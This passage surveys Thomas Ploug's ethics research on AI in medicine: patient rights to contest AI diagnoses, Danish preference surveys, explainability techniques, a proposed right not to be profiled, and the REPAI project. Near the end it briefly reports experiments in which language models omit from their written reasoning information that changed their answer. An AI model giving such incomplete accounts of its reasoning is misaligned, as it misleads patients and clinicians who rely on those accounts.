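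Ploug and Holm consider such regulation necessary but inadequate. It reduces risk across a population, but it gives individual patients no means of dealing with the risk that remains. Regulators also cannot predict how much automation bias and deskilling will follow once hospitals run many systems at once. If regulators adjust the criteria for risk, the effect on a particular patient is hard to predict. Ploug and Holm also find the approach paternalistic, because officials decide for everyone which risks are acceptable.

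In a 2025 commentary, Ploug, Holm and three co-authors applied this criticism to the final Act. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they asked for rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, to give or withdraw consent, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data. Ploug argued that patients differ in how much they care about accuracy and bias, and in how much they want AI involved in their care.

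They are right that patients get little from existing law. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (2024) finds no right in the AI Act to avoid automated medical decisions, and no explicit one among patients' rights in European law. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for a list of uses that includes emergency triage and leaves out most diagnostic devices. The GDPR's right to avoid automated decisions covers only those based solely on automated processing, so it seems not to help when a doctor genuinely reviews the AI's advice.

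New rights are less certain to protect the patients who most need protection. Ploug and Holm note that patients typically seek second opinions when they are already uncertain about the diagnosis. A patient whom the AI has wrongly reassured lacks that reason to seek one, and a very ill or poorly educated patient may not manage to use the right at all. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues more generally that formal rights do not necessarily protect anyone, and that regulators should test whether safeguards work in practice. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, published by Bioethics Today, adds that a patient's consent cannot justify using a tool that the doctor has good reason to think faulty. Someone has to check the evidence before the patient makes any choice, which is a strong argument for keeping risk-based regulation central.

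### What the Danish public wants

Ploug and Holm also surveyed the public, with Sundby and other colleagues, for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They invited 1,678 people from a Danish consumer panel, chosen to represent the adult population, and 1,027 completed the survey. In each of twelve tasks, respondents chose one of three imaginary AI systems for use in hospitals or rejected them all. The systems differed in six attributes, and the choices showed how much weight respondents gave each one.

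| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| Performance compared with a physician | 6.6% |
| Diagnosis or treatment planning | 3.0% |
| Severity of the disease | 1.5% |

The weights depend on the options offered, so they do not show that Danes generally care four times as much about explanation as about accuracy. Every system in the survey performed at least as well as a physician. Ploug and colleagues chose this minimum because they did not expect hospitals to introduce anything worse, and they acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. They also described performance in words such as "somewhat better", without saying how many extra patients would get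 the right diagnosis.

In the detailed scores, going from no explanation to one weaker than a physician's raised a system's score by 0.57, about as much as going from "equally good" to "significantly better" performance (0.59). Going from the weaker explanation to one as good as a physician's added another 1.38. So respondents most valued the kind of explanation they get from a doctor, and Ploug and Holm concede that their list of information does not amount to such an explanation. The survey supports explainability more clearly than it supports contestability.

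Other studies conflict. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey of dermatology patients who gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. It also describes a UK citizens' jury study in which participants had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one. In health care, 86 to 92% chose accuracy, but in criminal justice participants preferred explanation. The jury's question is closer to the choice a hospital would face if the most accurate system were also the hardest to explain.

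Holm and Ploug's *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (2023) reports a survey that also covered decisions outside medicine. In December 2021, 643 of 900 invited Danes rated the importance of five safeguards in decisions ranging from medical diagnosis and early retirement pensions to consumer loans and parking tickets. The safeguards were knowing that AI was involved, human responsibility, knowing that the system does not discriminate, a human who can explain the decision, and performance at least as good as a human's. On a scale from 1 (completely agree that the safeguard is important) to 5 (completely disagree), every average was below 2. The averages ranged from 1.36 (for human responsibility) to 1.61 for diagnosis, and from 1.68 to 1.90 for parking tickets.

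The small differences suggest that people want these protections almost everywhere. But it is easy to agree that a safeguard is important, and Holm and Ploug acknowledge that the survey did not ask anyone to give up one safeguard for another. Almost a third of respondents also said they knew nothing about AI.

### Accuracy, double standards and cost

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should value accuracy above explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote his warning that "any preference for less accurate models" puts patients at risk. London also observed that doctors often do not know why a treatment works, and that rigorous testing is frequently more reliable than theory. For example, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues note that doctors used general anaesthesia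 routinely for many years without knowing exactly how it makes people unconscious.

One reply is that results from drug trials usually carry over to other hospitals, while an AI system's results may not. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did during training, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They answer that doctors don't need an explanation of each output to anticipate such failures, because they can use information about how developers built and tested the system. They reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus.

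Ploug and Holm try to avoid the choice. They reject the demand for "simulatability", meaning that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, because it would rule out some of the best systems. They say contestability doesn't reduce the performance of any type of AI. This is convincing for most of the thirteen items, which concern the system's history, its tests and the people around it, but less so for the key indicators, which have to come from the model itself. With a black box, the hospital would need an extra technique, such as a heat map that colours the parts of an image that influenced the result. In 2025 Ploug co-wrote a paper questioning how useful such techniques are.

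Knowing the key indicators behind a prediction can help a doctor spot a dangerous mistake. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues describe a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. Patients with asthma had died less often in the training data because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, but a doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for low risk would probably have been suspicious.

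Another objection is that Ploug and Holm hold machines to a higher standard than doctors. In 2020 they answered that patients should be able to contest both, but with different questions, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. They added that doctors are arguably black boxes too, because nobody can fully replicate their reasoning. In 2023, however, they defended a special right for patients diagnosed with the help of AI, partly by saying that a doctor's diagnostic reasoning can be "fully replicated stepwise". These claims are hard to reconcile, and the earlier one seems more plausible. The case for a special right is stronger if it relies on automation bias and repeated errors.

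Ploug and Holm accept that the rights they propose would cost money. Hospitals would have to collect information, train staff and arrange second opinions. They hope that competition will make AI second opinions affordable, but leave open exactly when a public service or insurer should pay for one. Ploug and Holm do not estimate the total cost, so it is hard to judge whether the rights meet their own condition of proportionality.

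### Language models in the clinic

Ploug and Holm drew up the list with dedicated diagnostic systems in mind. Doctors now also use large language models, which can answer questions on almost any subject, and the list suits these models poorly. A hospital can find out which mammograms a screening tool was trained on, but it will usually not know which texts influenced a general-purpose model's answers about chest pain, or who labelled those texts. Such a model also has no single performance figure, because its accuracy varies with the disease and with how the doctor words the question.

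Ploug and Holm anticipated part of this problem by proposing that patients receive the latest test results for systems that change over time. A hospital could likewise test a language model on the tasks its doctors use it for and report the results. It could also record the doctor's prompts and the model's outputs, which would answer most of the questions about data and the division of labour. The questions about training data would remain largely unanswered unless developers disclosed much more.

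Language models also affect the argument for a second opinion. They can give different answers to the same question, so the simple claim that an AI system always repeats its errors does not hold for them. They can also discuss a diagnosis with a patient and adjust the explanation to that person, which Ploug and Holm had expected to remain a human strength for much longer. But a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a patient could contest reasons that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

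Refusal also becomes harder, because a model may summarise the patient's record, look up research or draft notes without proposing a diagnosis. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* advises clinicians to ask which of these uses the patient objects to, say whether a model contributes materially to any of them, and work out which they can safely avoid. The law may offer little help. *From Bench to Bedside* points out that the EU's medical device rules apply only to tools marketed for a medical purpose, so a doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot may be using a system that nobody has approved for diagnosis.

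## AI profiling, the limits of explainable AI, and public comment

In 2023 Ploug turned to AI profiling, the use of AI to infer someone's traits or likely behaviour from data about them. Unlike hospital patients, people profiled from what they post online may not know that their health is being assessed. Studies suggest that machine-learning models can predict depression and other mental health conditions from Instagram photos and tweets.

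### A right not to be profiled

In *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, a 2023 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Ploug argues that nobody may use AI to profile people from publicly available data without their explicit informed consent. In 2021 he and Søren Holm had published a comment whose title referred only to a right to contest profiling based on social media data. The new right is stronger because it requires the profiler to ask first, whereas people can contest a profile only after finding out that it exists.

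Ploug starts with personal data in general, arguing that we have a claim to have it protected because others can use what they know about us to control or stigmatise us. Best of AI's online summary *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2024) lists arguments from "social pressure", an "open future" and stigmatisation. The phrase "open future" recalls the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that adults should not close off a child's options before the child is old enough to choose. A prediction could close off options in a similar way, for example if an employer rejects an applicant because a model predicts depression that the applicant may never have.

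Ploug then claims that AI profiling exposes people to control and stigma more than other kinds of data processing do, which he calls the exceptionalism of AI profiling. His case depends heavily on this claim, because inferring something about a person's health from public data can't be wrong in itself. A friend who suspects depression after reading several gloomy posts does the same, and few would say the friend needs consent.

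Unlike the friend, a company using AI can score millions of people at little cost and sell the results. Its model may also use details people wouldn't think to hide, such as the colours in their photos, so being careful about what they write doesn't protect them. These differences matter, but they depend on who does the profiling and why. A worried parent who runs one teenager's posts through a chatbot is closer to the friend than to the company, yet the right Ploug proposes would seem to cover both the parent and the company. A rule about what employers, insurers and authorities may do with such predictions would be narrower and might prevent most of the harm.

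Profiling can go wrong even when the profiler means well. *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?* gives the example of Samaritans Radar, an app that the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned tweets for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up for the service. The people being monitored had not signed up, and critics pointed out that a bully could use the alerts to learn when a victim was most vulnerable. The charity suspended the app within two weeks. Aalborg University lists Ploug as a co-author of two related papers, a 2023 study of how people with suicidal thoughts communicate in a social media group and a later one on the ethical dilemmas of public health research on Facebook.

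Ploug also argues that the GDPR does not secure the right he wants. The text gives him some support. Its right to avoid automated decisions does not cover a profile that nobody has acted on yet, and its restrictions on health data make an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It is less clear that this exception extends to inferences, because someone who posts holiday photos has not made public a diagnosis inferred from them.

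Sune Holm (not Ploug's regular co-author Søren Holm) objected in the same journal in May 2023, in *Should People Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*. Ploug replied that July with *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, which summarises two of Holm's objections. The first is that people sometimes have reason to prefer attempts at social control that use accurate AI predictions. For example, if a town is going to send social workers to residents it considers at risk of suicide, a resident might prefer that it use an accurate model rather than a crude guess from age, sex and neighbourhood. The second is that the right burdens people unfairly, because it allows them to consent to profiling.

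Ploug holds that neither objection is a reason not to introduce the right. He could easily answer the one about accurate predictions, since people who want the town to use the model can consent to it. But relying on consent makes the other objection more pressing. If an employer or insurer may ask for consent, people who need the job or the policy will find it hard to say no, and refusing may suggest that they have something to hide. Ploug's own research with Søren Holm on consent given out of habit adds to this worry. Banning the most dangerous uses outright would spare people the choice, but it would also prevent those who want to be profiled in these ways from agreeing to it.

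### What explanation methods can tell a patient

Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that the techniques engineers use to explain AI leave many of patients' reasonable questions unanswered.

They adopt the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation must supply what a particular person does not know and wants to know. If an adult asks why Jones died, "All men are mortal" explains nothing, because the adult already knew that. A long history of smoking is a good answer to a patient who asks why they have lung cancer, even though a biologist could say much more about mutations. A correct answer can also address a different question from the one the person meant. A patient who asks why the clinic used a contrast agent in an ultrasound scan may hear how contrast reflects sound waves, when they wanted to know whether the doctor suspects a particular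 disease.

A complete account of a neural network's calculation would also fail as an explanation, because nobody could interpret it. It would list the weights in every layer and end with, say, a 77% chance of one disease and a 10% chance of another. Researchers have therefore developed techniques that simplify the account.

One of the most widely used is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which works with any type of model. Suppose a system gives a patient a 77% chance of having a disease. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs them through the system and records how the result changes. It then fits a simple formula to these results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. With invented numbers, the formula might be:

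chance = 0.20 + 0.42 × (raised blood marker) + 0.15 × (weight loss) + 0.00 × (age over 60)

Each item in brackets is 1 if the patient has the feature and 0 if not. This patient has all three, so the total is 0.77. The blood marker mattered most to the result, and age did not matter.

Relevance propagation works backwards through a neural network's layers from the output, scoring each input's contribution compared with a neutral starting state. Heat maps of medical images show where the important feature is but not what it is. If the corner of a lung lights up, the cause could be a shadow, a texture or a mark left by the equipment.

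Ploug and Holm say that such explanations are general, and that the techniques identify the features a system uses when it classifies people as having a disease but do not explain why it gave that result in a particular case. This misdescribes the techniques. The "local" in LIME refers to a single prediction, and Ploug and Holm themselves write that it works "around a specific output". The formula above applies only to one patient and people very like them. Likewise, a heat map applies to one image, and relevance scores apply to one input. Engineers can combine many such results into a general picture, but that is an additional step.

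Ploug and Holm have a better case when a patient asks why they have one disease and not another. A doctor normally compares rival explanations of the symptoms and can say why she rejected one. A system that reports 77% and 10% ranks two possibilities without explaining why. But even here, the techniques can do more than Ploug and Holm allow. A user can often make a separate heat map for each candidate disease and compare them, and other methods search for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the diagnosis. That would help patients find out what would lead to a reconsideration, which Ploug and Holm included in their 2020 list of what patients should be able to learn.

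But their main conclusion does not depend on the claim about individual cases. Even from an accurate account of one result, the patient learns which features influenced it, not whether it is right. Ploug and Holm describe three interests that may prompt a patient's question, and the patient with the 77% result could have any of them when asking "Why do you think I have this?"

The patient may want certainty before agreeing to an operation, and so need to know how accurate the system is and why the doctor decided to rely on it. They may be surprised, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis, and need to know why the evidence does not support the neighbour's disease in their own case. They may also suspect that the developer has a commercial interest, or that the staff do not know how to use the system. Hearing that the blood marker counted most and weight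 loss second would answer none of these questions, though it might reduce the surprise if the neighbour's blood test was normal. Ploug and Holm think that a suspicious patient arguably needs an effective way to contest the diagnosis as well as an explanation.

The explanation a patient hears has also typically been simplified twice, first by the technique used to explain the AI system and then by the doctor. Ploug and Holm want health professionals to learn how to find out what is really puzzling a patient, as well as the technical side of AI.

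This is sensible advice, but the evidence is thin. Ploug and Holm drew up the patients' questions themselves, without interviews, and they expect that many patients, perhaps most, will not ask for any explanation. They also go too far in concluding that the output of an explanation technique will only rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a diagnosis. In one of their own examples, a patient learns from an explanation that a certain feature is important to the diagnosis, but knows that they never had the test that measures it, which gives them an excellent reason to object.

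Ploug and Holm put the "reasoning processes" of AI in quotation marks because, they say, current systems have no mental representations of any reasoning, though they add a question mark after "current". Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text discusses the patient's own case and can compare rival diagnoses, so it is much closer than a list of features to what a surprised patient wants. It is less useful to a suspicious patient, because experiments have found that models sometimes leave out of it information that changed their answer.

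### REPAI

The project REPAI ("Responsible AI for Value Creation"), which runs from September 2023 to August 2027, combines Ploug's interests in profiling and explanation. The Grundfos Foundation is giving it 24 million Danish kroner (about €3.2 million), according to Aalborg University's *New AAU research examining the dilemma between responsible and value-creating AI*. Ploug is responsible for the ethics, Thomas Moeslund for the technology and Jeppe Agger Nielsen for governance, and the three take turns leading the project. The universities of Copenhagen and Aarhus are partners, and Søren Holm is one of the international collaborators. The researchers aim to help companies and public bodies build AI that is useful, ethical and lawful, and to propose changes to AI legislation.

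REPAI describes its subject as profiling and the ability to predict or categorise people and their actions. Its first two cases are video surveillance of a harbour front, meant to reduce drownings, with the video software company Milestone Systems, and AI in elderly care, with Aalborg Municipality.

These cases are a hard test for the right that Ploug proposed in 2023. A municipality can ask an elderly person for consent, but nobody can ask everyone who walks along a harbour. A camera system that only recognises a person in the water hardly profiles anyone, but one that predicted from people's movements that they were about to jump would infer their state of mind from their public behaviour. Such an inference is close to what Ploug thinks requires consent, yet many people would welcome it, as Sune Holm's objection suggests.

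Milestone also partly funds a PhD project that Ploug co-supervises. According to Aalborg University's *Constructing an interdisciplinary framework for ethical AI*, the project looks for ways for organisations to make responsible AI part of their product management. Such partnerships can give researchers access to products and the people who build them, but the company has a commercial interest in the researchers' conclusions.

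In 2025 eight REPAI researchers, including Ploug, Moeslund and the Copenhagen law professor Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen, co-wrote two conference papers about explainable AI (XAI), which Aalborg University lists as "Conceptual Misalignment in XAI" and "Position: We Fool Ourselves Thinking the 'X' in XAI is Useful". The first title suggests a problem with the concepts, which is also where Ploug and Holm start when they distinguish kinds of explanation. The second is blunter, and Moeslund's involvement is notable because he works on the technology itself. Ploug nevertheless continues to work on XAI. He and the computer scientist Kamal Nasrollahi are the principal investigators of another project, "XAI for Safety and Security".

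### Comments in the press

When Aalborg University announced REPAI, it reported Ploug's view that AI legislation could fail by protecting citizens too little, restricting businesses unreasonably, or being too complex for individual companies to implement. The warning about complexity also applies to his own proposals, since each new patient right would give hospitals and developers more to do.

Ploug appeared in press coverage of the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act in March 2024, and a week later in a story about Elon Musk's refusal to remove hateful content from the social network X. According to a Danish headline in October 2025, "Professor Thomas" had used ChatGPT as a "makker" (a mate or partner) until it locked him out. According to another headline two days later, Danish researchers agreed with a Dutch warning about "untrustworthy" chatbots. The warning probably came from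 the Dutch data protection authority, which had just told voters not to rely on chatbots for advice in that month's election.

Ploug has received more coverage for stories about public bodies and personal data than for stories about AI. The former include pieces on the 2024 blood sample case and 13 pieces from November 2025 about a leading candidate for office who had complained to the Data Protection Agency because at least 18 municipal employees had looked at his case files. The university lists five pieces about ChatGPT and two about the AI Act.

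In its *Expert list*, Aalborg University offers Ploug to journalists as a commentator on ethics, AI regulation, privacy, data ethics, and surveillance and misinformation. The listed topics do not include superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI.
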